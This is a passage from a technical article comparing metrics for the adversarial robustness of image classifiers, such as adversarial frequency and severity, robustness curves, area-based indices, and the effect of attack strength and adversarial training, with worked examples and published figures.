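$1 - R(\varepsilon)$ equals φ if the classifier makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, or if every misclassified input has another label within ε. The two are also equal under *MACER*'s convention, which assigns misclassified inputs a distance of zero. Otherwise $1 - R(\varepsilon)$ is larger than φ, by at most the ordinary error rate. The difference hardly matters for Bastani and colleagues' MNIST network, which has an error rate of 0.92%, but it could matter a great deal for a network with as many errors as CaffeNet. The gap is probably smaller than the error rate in most cases, because misclassified images tend to lie close to the decision boundary, as Mickisch and colleagues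 found.

The attack success rate is a third quantity that is easy to confuse with both. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* defines it as the share of correctly classified inputs on which an attack can fool the network, whereas robust accuracy is a share of the whole test set. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in that paper has an accuracy of 84.22% without attack and 49.43% under attack at ε = 8/255. Its attack success rate is (84.22 − 49.43)/84.22, or 41.31%, and $1 - R(\varepsilon)$ is 50.57%. Its adversarial frequency could be anywhere between 34.79% and 50.57%, depending on how many of the images misclassified without attack also change label under a perturbation of at most ε. These figures are all based on the same attack, network and threshold, but they differ by up to 16 percentage points.

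Robust accuracy has its own version of the capped mean distance. If misclassified inputs have distance zero, the capped mean is

$$\int_0^\varepsilon R(t)\, dt,$$

the area under the graph of robust accuracy up to ε. Several recent summaries are of this kind but choose the upper limit differently. Scionis and colleagues integrate up to the size at which their strongest combination of attacks has fooled the model on every input. That limit is the largest distance found in the test set and changes from model to model, which suits their purpose of comparing attacks on the same model.

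McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, stop at the perturbation size where accuracy drops below the minimum an application needs. They reason that nobody would use the classifier beyond that point, so differences there don't matter. If all five inputs in the example start out correctly classified and the minimum is 50%, the limit is 18 before the improvement and 24 after it. The area rises from 14 to 19.6, which is a larger increase than in the capped mean distance because the limit also rises.

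### Large distances, image size and misclassified inputs

Before Bastani and colleagues introduced their thresholded statistics, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined a classifier's robustness as the mean of the ℓ2 distances. The paper contrasts this with the margin of a support vector machine, a linear classifier. The margin is the smallest distance over all training points, so one input on the boundary reduces it to zero but hardly affects the mean. But a few very distant inputs can raise the mean a lot. If the largest distance in the example were 400 instead of 40, the mean would be 92 instead of 20, while the frequency, severity, capped mean and median would stay the same.

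The same problem affects the average certified radius, which is the mean of the distances that randomised smoothing guarantees, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier which gives every input the same label can score arbitrarily high on this metric, given enough noise samples. With noise of σ = 1, 100,000 noisy copies per input and the standard error probability of 0.001, the largest radius that the method can certify is about 3.8. If there are two equally common classes, the constant classifier gets this radius on the half of the inputs that it labels correctly and zero on the rest, for a mean of 1.9. A classifier that labels every input correctly on 90% of its noisy copies has a mean of at most 1.28. Capping the radii at 1 reverses the order, giving the constant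 classifier a mean of 0.5 and the other a mean of 1.

Sun and colleagues also showed that training can exploit the metric. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its certified radius by 0.7σ, as much as raising the probability from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. They discarded hard images during training and gave easy ones more weight, among other changes, and obtained the best average radius reported for CIFAR-10 at the time. Of the ten papers they reviewed that customised their models and claimed state-of-the-art results, seven based the claim on this average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

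DeepFool's mean relative perturbation is also sensitive to large distances. The extra weight it gives dark images makes this worse, since a single nearly black image can dominate the mean. Frequency and severity don't have that problem, but they require ε to be on the same scale as the pixels.

The median is much less sensitive to extreme distances. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses it for this reason, assigning a distance of zero to misclassified inputs and infinity to inputs for which the attack finds no adversarial example. A single failed attack would make the mean infinite, while the median becomes infinite only if the attack fails on more than half of the inputs. The median is also the threshold at which the adversarial frequency φ reaches 50%. Computing it doesn't require choosing ε, but most changes away from the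 middle of the distribution don't affect it. If the smallest distance in the example rose from 4 to 17, the median would still be 18, although the most vulnerable input had become far more robust. The capped mean distance would rise from 14.8 to 17.4.

| Measure | Very large distances | Norm of the image | Inputs misclassified from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial frequency | count only as "above ε" | no correction | count if the label can change within ε |
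| Adversarial severity | left out | no correction | included if the label can change within ε |
| Capped mean distance | count as ε | no correction | treated like any other input |
| Plain mean distance | can dominate | no correction | treated like any other input |
| Mean relative perturbation | can dominate | divides by it | treated like any other input |
| Median distance | little effect | no correction | depends on the convention; zero in the 2019 paper |
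| Robust accuracy | count only as "above ε" | no correction | always count as failures |

The last column assumes Bastani and colleagues' definition of ρ for every measure except the median and robust accuracy. Under that definition, a constant classifier has an infinite distance everywhere and a perfect frequency of zero at every threshold, but its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes would be 10%. Anyone who reports frequency should therefore also report ordinary accuracy, as Bastani and colleagues do.

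Frequency, severity, robust accuracy and the capped mean distance also depend on the threshold ε. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) gives a case in which one model does better at a threshold of 0.3 and another does better at 0.35.

### Other meanings of severity

Some papers use the word "severity" for a different quantity. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, cite Bastani and colleagues for adversarial severity but define it as the expected distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, with no threshold. They present its independence from ε as an advantage over frequency. When ε is larger than every distance, μ equals this plain mean. For a smaller ε, the two can move in opposite directions. In the five-input example, the improvement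 raises the plain mean from 20 to 23.2 and lowers Bastani's severity from 11.3 to 4.

A larger value is better under both definitions, but values from one are not comparable with values from the other. Buzhinsky and colleagues report a severity of 0.089 for an ordinarily trained MNIST network and 0.170 for one trained on noisy images. These are mean ℓ2 distances divided by the square root of the number of input values, which makes results for images of different resolutions easier to compare.

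Buzhinsky and colleagues also moved both measures into the latent space of a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. A small change to that list alters features of the object instead of individual pixels. Their latent severities are mean distances in this space. Their counterparts of frequency are the share of inputs whose distance is above a threshold, so a higher value is better. On three image datasets, the latent measures correlated with a classifier's ordinary accuracy, not with its robustness to pixel changes. They tried finding the latent distances with DeepFool, but it often diverged, so they used projected gradient descent with several restarts.

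The canary audit uses "severity" in a sense close to Bastani's, but does not cite Bastani's paper. The auditors deliberately mislabel a few training images, called "canaries", train the network, and then look for the smallest perturbation that brings back the original label. Coverage is the share of canaries they can recover, and severity is the mean radius at which recovery first succeeds. The auditors insist on reporting the two separately instead of combining them into a single score.

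The same difficulty arises in the canary audit. When the auditors chose canaries at random, they recovered 53.91% within 8/255, at a mean radius of 3.97/255. When they used gradients to choose images likely to lie near a boundary, they recovered 64.29%, at a mean radius of 5.11/255. The second set has higher coverage but looks less severe because its mean radius is larger. If each mean covers only the recovered canaries, as the limited search range suggests, then counting every unrecovered canary as 8/255 gives mean distances of about 5.8/255 and 6.1/255. By that measure the two sets were about equally easy to recover on average, and the large difference in severity comes mostly from which canaries entered the mean.

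### Use in later work

Surveys have continued to include both of Bastani and colleagues' measures. Serban and colleagues restated them in 2018, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) restated them too, but noted that they still require an upper bound on the perturbation. In 2024, Wang and colleagues listed them with DeepFool's mean relative perturbation and a plain mean distance by Ruan and colleagues as ways to turn distances at single inputs into a global measure.

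Most experimenters used a different metric. *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* noted in 2018 that most papers measured accuracy on adversarial examples, and objected that this reveals very little about how large a perturbation has to be. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues still describe robust accuracy at a fixed ε as the main metric. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, computes it with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is nearly the complement of adversarial frequency, so frequency is still measured in effect, but severity has no equivalent in the standard rankings.

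Another reviewer of Bastani and colleagues' paper called both statistics reasonable but considered the full distribution of distances more informative. The formula for μ supports this view, since the frequencies at all thresholds up to ε determine the severity, but one frequency and one severity do not determine the distribution.

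## From one threshold to the whole robustness curve

Plotted for every ε, the adversarial frequency φ(f, ε) is the cumulative distribution of the distance ρ, which climbs as ε grows. The robustness curve is almost its mirror image. To make the match exact, give every input that the classifier gets wrong from the start a distance of zero, and write $\rho_0$ for the distance under this rule. The robust accuracy is then

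$$R(\varepsilon) = \Pr[\rho_0(x) > \varepsilon] = 1 - \Pr[\rho_0(x) \le \varepsilon].$$

The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy, R(0), and falls from there.

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed replacing "point-wise" measures, which describe a model at a single threshold, with robustness curves. Cinà and colleagues call the same graph a security evaluation curve, and Scionis and colleagues call it a robustness–perturbation curve. Some papers instead plot the share of inputs that fail, so their curves rise.

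### One run or many

A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for every image, so a single run over the test set gives an estimate of the whole curve, which falls by one image's share at each distance. A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it fooled the classifier within the chosen ε, so a run gives one point. That point is also an upper bound on the curve at larger thresholds, because a perturbation that fits within 8 grey levels also fits within 12, but it doesn't show how the curve falls before ε. To get a curve for AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten thresholds for each model and join the points with straight lines.

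Because attack distances are upper bounds, the estimated curve is never below the true one, and more computation can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues use this to stop some evaluations early. If a new model's curve after an attack with less computation is already below an established model's curve after the full attack, the new model can't rank higher. In their example, a third of the full computation was enough to reject one CIFAR-10 model. They conclude that the rejected model is less robust at every perturbation size. That conclusion is too strong, because the established model's curve is also an upper estimate, and a better attack might lower it below the rejected model's curve.

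### Crossing curves

Suppose two models classify the same five images correctly. The distances, in grey levels, are 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14 for model A and 2, 5, 13, 20 and 25 for model B, with the images in the same order.

| ε | R(ε), model A | R(ε), model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 20% | 60% |
| 16 | 0% | 40% |

Model A is ahead at every threshold ε from 2 to 9, and model B is ahead from 10 to 25. The correct ranking therefore depends on the threshold, with A ahead at ε = 8 and B ahead by a wide margin at ε = 12.

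Two classifiers' robustness curves can cross any number of times. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that for any two finite sets of thresholds with no member in common, there are two classifiers such that one is more robust at every threshold in the first set and the other at every threshold in the second. Their construction works even when each input is a single number. One class lies to the left of a wide gap and the other to the right. The first classifier has its boundary near the left edge of the gap, and the second has its boundary near the right edge. Both are perfectly accurate, but the left-hand inputs alone determine the first classifier's curve and the right-hand inputs alone determine the second's, so moving the inputs on one side changes only one curve.

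The robustness curves of real models can cross too. Risse and colleagues compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each trained in a different way, under ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows the networks' robust accuracy, converted from the reported error rates.

| Training | R(1/255) | R(4/255) | R(8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial examples | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
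| Wide margins and adversarial examples | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, training on adversarial examples ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last, by only one point, at 8/255. All three thresholds are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use.

These numbers come from attacks, so the attack could have been weaker on some models than on others. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, found a crossing that this can't explain, because they used a complete verifier. For two MNIST networks, they computed the share of correctly classified training images whose label provably can't be changed by a perturbation of size up to ε. At ε = 0.012, the share was 100% for the first network and 93% for the second. At ε = 0.04, it was 49% for the first and 66%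 for the second.

A curve can also show that a model scores well because it was trained for the threshold being tested. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Risse and colleagues found models whose curves change slope at roughly the ε used in training. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training moves the boundary only just past the threshold. Robust accuracy at that ε would then be high, but a slightly larger perturbation would fool the model on many more images.

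### Rank changes among thirty robust models

Scionis and colleagues ran the largest recent test of fixed-threshold rankings, evaluating 20 robust models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Across those sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted in rank by at least five places in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two in ℓ∞.

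These counts probably overstate the problem for anyone interested in thresholds close to the standard one. At a very small ε, the ranking nearly matches the ranking by ordinary accuracy, and at a very large ε, most models have robust accuracy near zero, so some models will nearly always change rank over a wide enough range. Individual pairs are more informative, and the table gives four. It lists each model's robust accuracy at the standard threshold and its Defense Optimality Index, which summarizes the whole curve and is explained in the next part. Labels starting with C are for CIFAR-10 models and those starting with I are for ImageNet models.

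| Pair | Norm and standard ε | Robust accuracy at that ε | Index for the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| C9 and C19 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 58.9% and 70.3% | 60.4 and 59.5 |
| C6 and C4 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.7% and 67.9% | 87.7 and 83.8 |
| I1 and I3 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 45.3% and 54.1% | 74.1 and 75.0 |
| I1 and I2 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 45.3% and 46.1% | 74.1 and 65.9 |

C19, trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, leads C9 by more than 11 points at the standard ℓ2 threshold. C9, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, overtakes it at larger perturbations and has a slightly higher index. I1 also overtakes I3 beyond 4/255. Scionis and colleagues call this the only such ℓ∞ case they observed, but their tables suggest others. C6 trails C4 and I1 trails I2 at the standard threshold, but C6 and I1 are well ahead on the index, so their curves must be higher elsewhere, most likely at larger ε. Both gaps at the threshold are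 small. C4 leads C6 by 12 images out of 1,000, and a different sample might remove that lead.

### The area under the curve

Curves can't be ranked directly, so several groups reduce each one to the area beneath it. The area up to ε is the mean of $\rho_0$ with each distance capped at ε, which equals the plain mean if no distance in the test set exceeds ε.

The area under the curve still depends on a choice of threshold, because someone has to choose the upper limit. In the example with five images, model A has the larger area up to ε = 8 (7.6 against 6.2), but model B has the larger area up to ε = 16 (10.4 against 10). The order changes at a limit of 15, well after the curves cross, because B's advantage at larger perturbations first has to offset its deficit at small ones.

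*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), which tests a classifier that learns from a stream of data, divides the area by the width of the range. This gives the average robust accuracy over the range, which is a percentage instead of a distance. The range runs from 0.05 to 0.35 in ℓ∞, so the average leaves out unperturbed images and perturbations smaller than about 13 grey levels. The paper measures accuracy at seven thresholds with a one-step gradient sign attack, which is likely to overestimate robustness at each of them.

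Cinà and colleagues warn that areas from different models aren't directly comparable, because the models start from different accuracies. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) repeats the warning. Both works use the area mainly to compare attacks on one model, where the starting accuracy is the same for every attack. When models are compared, the area reflects both accuracy and robustness, which may or may not be a fault depending on the question being asked.

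Dividing the area by the ordinary accuracy can make a model look more robust for misclassifying a fragile image. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, at distances 2, 10, 10, 10 and 10, for an area of 8.4. A second model is identical except that it misclassifies the first image. Its area is 8, but dividing by its accuracy of 80% raises the result to 10, above the first model's 8.4. Leaving misclassified images out of the curve, as Bosman and colleagues do, has the same effect. The undivided area, reported with the ordinary accuracy, seems better for comparing classifiers that people might use.

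### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that needs no reference ε. For each image, they record the largest distance that any model in a pool achieves. The defence frontier is the robustness curve of a hypothetical model that achieves this distance on every image. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier, with both areas measured up to the point where the frontier reaches zero.

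No model's distance on any image exceeds the frontier's, so the upper limit never cuts anything off and both areas are plain means. If $d(x; f)$ is the distance that the attacks found for model $f$ on image $x$, the definition reduces to

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_x d(x; f)}{\sum_x \max_g d(x; g)},$$

where $g$ runs over the pool. In the example with five images, the frontier's distances are 6, 9, 13, 20 and 25, with a mean of 14.6. The index is 10/14.6, or 68%, for model A and 13/14.6, or 89%, for model B.

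The value of the index depends on the pool. Suppose a third model joins, with distances 1, 1, 1, 1 and 60. The frontier's mean rises to 21.6, and the indices of A and B fall to 46% and 60%, although neither model has changed. Scionis and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and keep the pool fixed. However, it doesn't affect the ranking, because all models share the same denominator and the index therefore ranks them exactly as their mean distances do.

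The index is therefore sensitive to very large distances, as the mean is. The third model's prediction changes within one grey level on four images out of five, yet its index is 59%, well above model A's. This ranking depends on the upper limit of integration. Extending both areas to the end of the frontier counts in full robustness to perturbations far larger than anyone's chosen threat, whereas a limit at 8 grey levels would put model A first and the third model last. The index doesn't require a reference ε, but giving equal weight to every ε up to the largest distance in the pool is also a choice.

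The index also depends on the choice of norm. C6 has the highest index of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞, but ranks 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. C8, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, is in the top three in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th in ℓ∞. On ImageNet the rankings agree more closely across norms, and three models from one research group are near the top in all four.

The frontier is far above most individual models partly because different models are robust on different images. Bosman and colleagues compared twelve MNIST networks and found that the rank correlation between two networks' distances for the same test images averaged 0.39 and was only 0.13 for one pair.

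### The case for a fixed threshold

RobustBench, by contrast, ranks models at a single ε. For example, its documentation gives a robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 model from 2019. A fixed threshold has advantages for such a ranking.

When everyone uses the same threshold, researchers can compare a new model with old ones without rerunning the old ones. The threshold also defines a threat, such as an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. If a defender knows the attacker's limit, robustness beyond it doesn't matter, and an average over all thresholds could favour the wrong model.

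The number of queries is another consideration. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and can drop an image as soon as one succeeds. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, it needed between 192 and 6,691 queries per image at the standard ℓ∞ threshold, with the fewest on the least robust model. Their own most thorough evaluation allows up to 12,000 queries per image but yields the whole curve, whereas AutoAttack would have to run again for each further point.

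The argument from a stated threat is weaker in practice because few benchmarks start from a threat. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the usual thresholds. They also reviewed 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported robustness at a single threshold, five at a few, and only five across the full range. Three of those last five analysed randomised smoothing, which already produces a radius for every image.

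Risse and colleagues suggest judging a threshold by the data. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. An ε of 0.3 is therefore reasonable on MNIST but impossible to satisfy fully on the traffic signs. They place the start of the conflict between accuracy and robustness at the full distance, but it begins at half of it. If two images with different labels are 0.07 apart, the image midway between them is 0.035 from each, and a classifier that is right and robust at that radius would have to give it both labels. For the traffic signs, 0.035 is about 9 grey levels, barely above the usual 8. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is about 34 levels, so 8/255 is well within what a classifier could achieve. (These limits come from the closest pair of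 images in each dataset, and most images are much farther from any other class.)

Some researchers compromise by testing a few thresholds. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that many existing works use a single ε, typically 8/255, but runs AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Those four points are enough to reveal a crossing like the one in Risse's table, though not one beyond 8/255.

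A published curve includes the score at the standard ε, so reporting the curve takes more computation but keeps results comparable. The curve doesn't show which ε matters, however. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider where along the curve robustness matters most for their use, which amounts to choosing a threshold or a range after seeing the curve. If one model's curve is above another's at every ε, comparing them doesn't require this choice.

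### Fitting a distribution to the distances

If the distances followed a known distribution, a few would be enough to estimate the whole curve. Bosman and colleagues tested this on twelve fully connected MNIST networks, with up to 100 training and 100 test images each. For every correctly classified image, they searched a grid of thresholds 0.002 apart for the largest ε at which the verifier could prove the label stays the same. The search took about three and a half hours of processor time per image on average.

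They then compared the results with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance is normally distributed:

$$\Pr[\rho \le \varepsilon] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \varepsilon - m}{s}\right).$$

Φ is the normal distribution function, and $m$ and $s$ determine the whole curve. With a median distance of 0.05 and $s = 0.5$, for example, 5% of the images have a distance below 0.022 and 8% have one above 0.1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted curves, didn't reject the log-normal form for 11 of the 12 networks. Bosman and colleagues suggest that the gradients may explain this form, since gradients in ordinarily trained networks are also close to log-normal. That would fit the formula for linear classifiers, where the distance is the score lead divided by the size of the gradient.

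Failing to reject a distribution doesn't confirm it, and a test on 100 images can easily miss a moderate misfit, particularly in the lower tail, where the most vulnerable images are. The log-normal fit also seems to depend on how the network was trained. Bosman and colleagues trained two of the MNIST designs on adversarial examples, using two methods for each, and the test rejected the log-normal form on the test images for all four networks. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the results were mixed and hard to interpret because the verifier often ran out of time or memory. For one CIFAR-10 design, it returned no answer at any threshold for 30% to 62% of the images, depending on the training.

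In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use the fit to compare networks with less computation. Their robustness margin is the largest ε that keeps the share of failures within a chosen tolerance σ, such as 5%. This reverses the usual reading of the curve, which starts from a chosen ε and gives a share of inputs. They argue that practitioners find it easier to choose a failure rate than a perturbation size.

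The margin is a quantile of the distances, so we can compute a confidence interval for it. With 100 distances and σ = 5%, the 95% interval runs from the second smallest distance to the eleventh smallest, whatever the distribution. Assuming a log-normal distribution narrows the interval. In tests on three MNIST networks, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 distances to reliably identify the more robust of two networks with this assumption, and at least 200 without it. Bosman and colleagues had rejected the log-normal form for one of the three networks, but the estimates still agreed with the reference value.

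The margin is still a single point on the curve, so when two models' curves cross, their ranking depends on the point chosen, as it does with robust accuracy. In the example with five images, model A's smallest distance is 6 and model B's is 2, so A has the larger margin for a small σ, but B has the larger median, 13 against 10. Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that the order of two networks can change with σ. None of their three networks had adversarial training. Bosman and colleagues found that such training often breaks the log-normal pattern, so the saving may not carry over to the robust models that benchmarks rank.

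## How the choice of attack changes the measured robustness

Nearly every curve, frequency and severity for a deep network rests on distances that an attack found. Such distances can be too long but never too short, so a weak attack makes the frequency too low and the robust accuracy too high, while the severity can err in either direction. Suppose an attack returns $c$ times the true distance for every input. It then counts an input only if the true distance is at most $\varepsilon/c$, which gives

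$$\hat\phi(\varepsilon) = \phi(\varepsilon/c), \qquad \hat\mu(\varepsilon) = c\,\mu(\varepsilon/c).$$

The factor $c$ raises the measured severity, but it also pushes the measured distances of the farther inputs past ε, and excluding those inputs lowers the severity. The two effects cancel when the true distances are spread evenly from zero to well beyond ε. With ε = 20 and $c = 2$, for example, the attack halves the measured frequency but leaves the severity at 10. Two attacks can therefore give the same severity and still differ greatly in strength.

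### Three attacks on one network

Bastani and colleagues tried three attacks on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using the 10,000 MNIST test images and a threshold of 20 grey levels. The fast gradient sign method, which moved every pixel by the full 20 levels, fooled the network on one test image and on four of the 60,000 training images. The L-BFGS attack found a label change within 20 levels for 132 test images, and the group's own linear program found one for 715. The network's measured adversarial frequency is therefore 0.01%, 1.32% or 7.15%, depending on the attack.

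Sampling error explains very little of the 5.8-point gap between the two frequencies. A frequency $\phi$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{\phi(1-\phi)/n}$, which is 0.26 percentage points for the linear program and 0.11 for L-BFGS. The standard error accounts for the random choice of test images, but not for vulnerable images that an attack misses, and L-BFGS missed at least 583. The two severities, 12.4 and 11.9 grey levels, are almost the same, much as in the example with evenly spread distances.

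Bastani and colleagues cite DeepFool but did not include it among their baselines. It might have come close to the linear program, because a single ℓ∞ DeepFool step that changes the label is never larger than the perturbation the linear program finds, apart from DeepFool's final scaling by 1.02. The experiment shows that the linear program was much stronger than L-BFGS on this network, but not that it was the strongest attack available in 2016.

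### Overfitting to an attack

At the time, researchers typically trained a network on the adversarial examples from one attack and then used the same attack to measure the improvement. Bastani and colleagues objected that the new network might resist only the examples this attack finds. To test this, they fine-tuned copies of LeNet for one or two rounds, some on L-BFGS examples and others on linear-program examples, and then measured every network with both attacks.

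| Examples used in fine-tuning | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by linear program | Capped mean by L-BFGS | Capped mean by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 1.32 ± 0.11% | 7.15 ± 0.26% | 11.9 | 12.4 | 19.89 | 19.46 |
| L-BFGS, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02 ± 0.10% | 6.89 ± 0.25% | 11.0 | 12.3 | 19.91 | 19.47 |
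| L-BFGS, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99 ± 0.10% | 6.97 ± 0.25% | 10.9 | 12.4 | 19.91 | 19.47 |
| Linear program, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18 ± 0.11% | 5.40 ± 0.23% | 12.8 | 12.2 | 19.92 | 19.58 |
| Linear program, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12 ± 0.11% | 5.03 ± 0.22% | 12.2 | 11.7 | 19.91 | 19.58 |

The ± values are standard errors. The capped means, which follow from the published frequencies and severities, count every distance above 20 as 20.

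Two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples cut the adversarial frequency by a quarter when it was measured with L-BFGS. When it was measured with the linear program, the frequency went from 7.15% to 6.97%, a change within sampling error. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted to the L-BFGS examples. It learned to classify those images correctly, but its label still changed at nearby points that L-BFGS had missed. Training on the linear program's examples lowered the frequency as measured with either attack.

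An experimenter using only L-BFGS would have ranked the two kinds of training the wrong way round, because L-BFGS gives an adversarial frequency of 0.99% after training on L-BFGS examples and 1.12% after training on linear-program examples. The difference is 13 images out of 10,000, and the capped means by L-BFGS are equal to two decimal places. The severities by L-BFGS are also noisy. Distances spread evenly between 0 and 20 have a standard deviation of 5.8, so an average over about 100 of them has a standard error of about 0.6.

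The same objection applies to the networks trained on the linear program's examples, since the large improvement, from 7.15% to 5.03%, was measured with the attack that supplied those examples. The only independent check is L-BFGS, which found 112 vulnerable images instead of 132. With independent samples, a difference of 20 images would be about 1.3 standard errors. The improvement is probably real, but the L-BFGS result is only weak evidence for it.

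For CIFAR-10, Bastani and colleagues report only the linear program's measurements. Their 23-layer network had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 grey levels. One round of fine-tuning changed these to 59.6% and 3.88, and lowered accuracy from 91.31% to 90.35%. If they used all 10,000 test images, each frequency has a standard error of 0.5 points. The capped mean distance rose from 9.4 to 10.4 grey levels, mostly because vulnerable images moved somewhat farther from a label change, and less because images moved beyond 20 levels. Bastani and colleagues thought large gains on such networks would need new techniques.

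### Fine-tuning with DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already compared training on two kinds of adversarial examples. They trained each of their two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the data, at half the learning rate, using only perturbed images. They used DeepFool's images for one version of each network and images from the fast gradient sign method for another. They then measured the mean relative perturbation with DeepFool.

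Fine-tuning on DeepFool's examples raised robustness by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network, the more accurate CIFAR-10 network. Fine-tuning on gradient sign examples sometimes made a network less robust, and it raised the test error of all four networks.

| Network | Test error before | After DeepFool examples | After gradient sign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
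| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the gradient sign perturbations were too large. In their comparison of attacks, the sign method needed perturbations as large as the image to fool LeNet on 90% of MNIST. Training on such images with their original labels fits the network to inputs it will never receive and that may no longer show the same digit. To test their explanation, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three before training, and the resulting networks were less robust than those trained with the original perturbations.

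Goodfellow and colleagues had reported the opposite effect on accuracy, with gradient sign examples lowering the error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. But they changed the training loss, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned on perturbed images alone. The drops in accuracy in the table are therefore evidence against only one way of using the sign method in training.

A further experiment showed that a weak attack can give a misleading picture of how robustness changes during training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again fine-tuned Network in Network on gradient sign examples, this time with the learning rate reduced by 90%, and measured its robustness after each pass with both attacks. Measured with DeepFool, the network became less robust after the first pass. The sign method didn't detect this loss and overestimated the effect of the training.

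The DeepFool paper treated DeepFool as the accurate measure of robustness, but it had also used DeepFool to generate the training examples that led to the 50% and 40% gains. Those gains could partly mean that DeepFool had become worse at finding the nearest boundary. A stronger attack on the same networks would have settled the question, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Later adversarial training

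Later work made the attack part of the training loop. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* traces this to a 2018 paper that wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + r, y) \Big].$$

For each training image, an attack searches for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss $J$ the most, and the training step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The 2018 paper used PGD, an iterative attack, for this search. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), PGD proved much stronger than a single gradient sign step, and training on its examples became the leading defence against gradient-based attacks.

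The formula shows why attack strength matters in training as well as in measurement. A weak attack finds a loss below the true maximum, so training minimises an underestimate. Training can lower this underestimate by moving the decision boundary away from the image, which increases ρ, or by making the attack fail while the boundary stays where it is, which does not.

Exact solvers have since confirmed, on small MNIST networks, that adversarial training can increase the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. However, it usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) says this trade-off motivates much current research, which looks for training methods that lose less accuracy. The early fine-tuning experiments did not show the trade-off, since accuracy rose slightly on every network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained with DeepFool.

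Adversarially trained networks also overfit to their training images. If training continues for too long, robust accuracy keeps rising on those images but falls on the test images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes this "robust overfitting" to the training loss and reports that a different formulation removes it. A stronger attack doesn't fix the problem because, unlike in Bastani's network, the overfitting is to the images and not to an attack.

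Robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths each on 16 models. In the worst case over all attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average result had improved.

### Gradient masking

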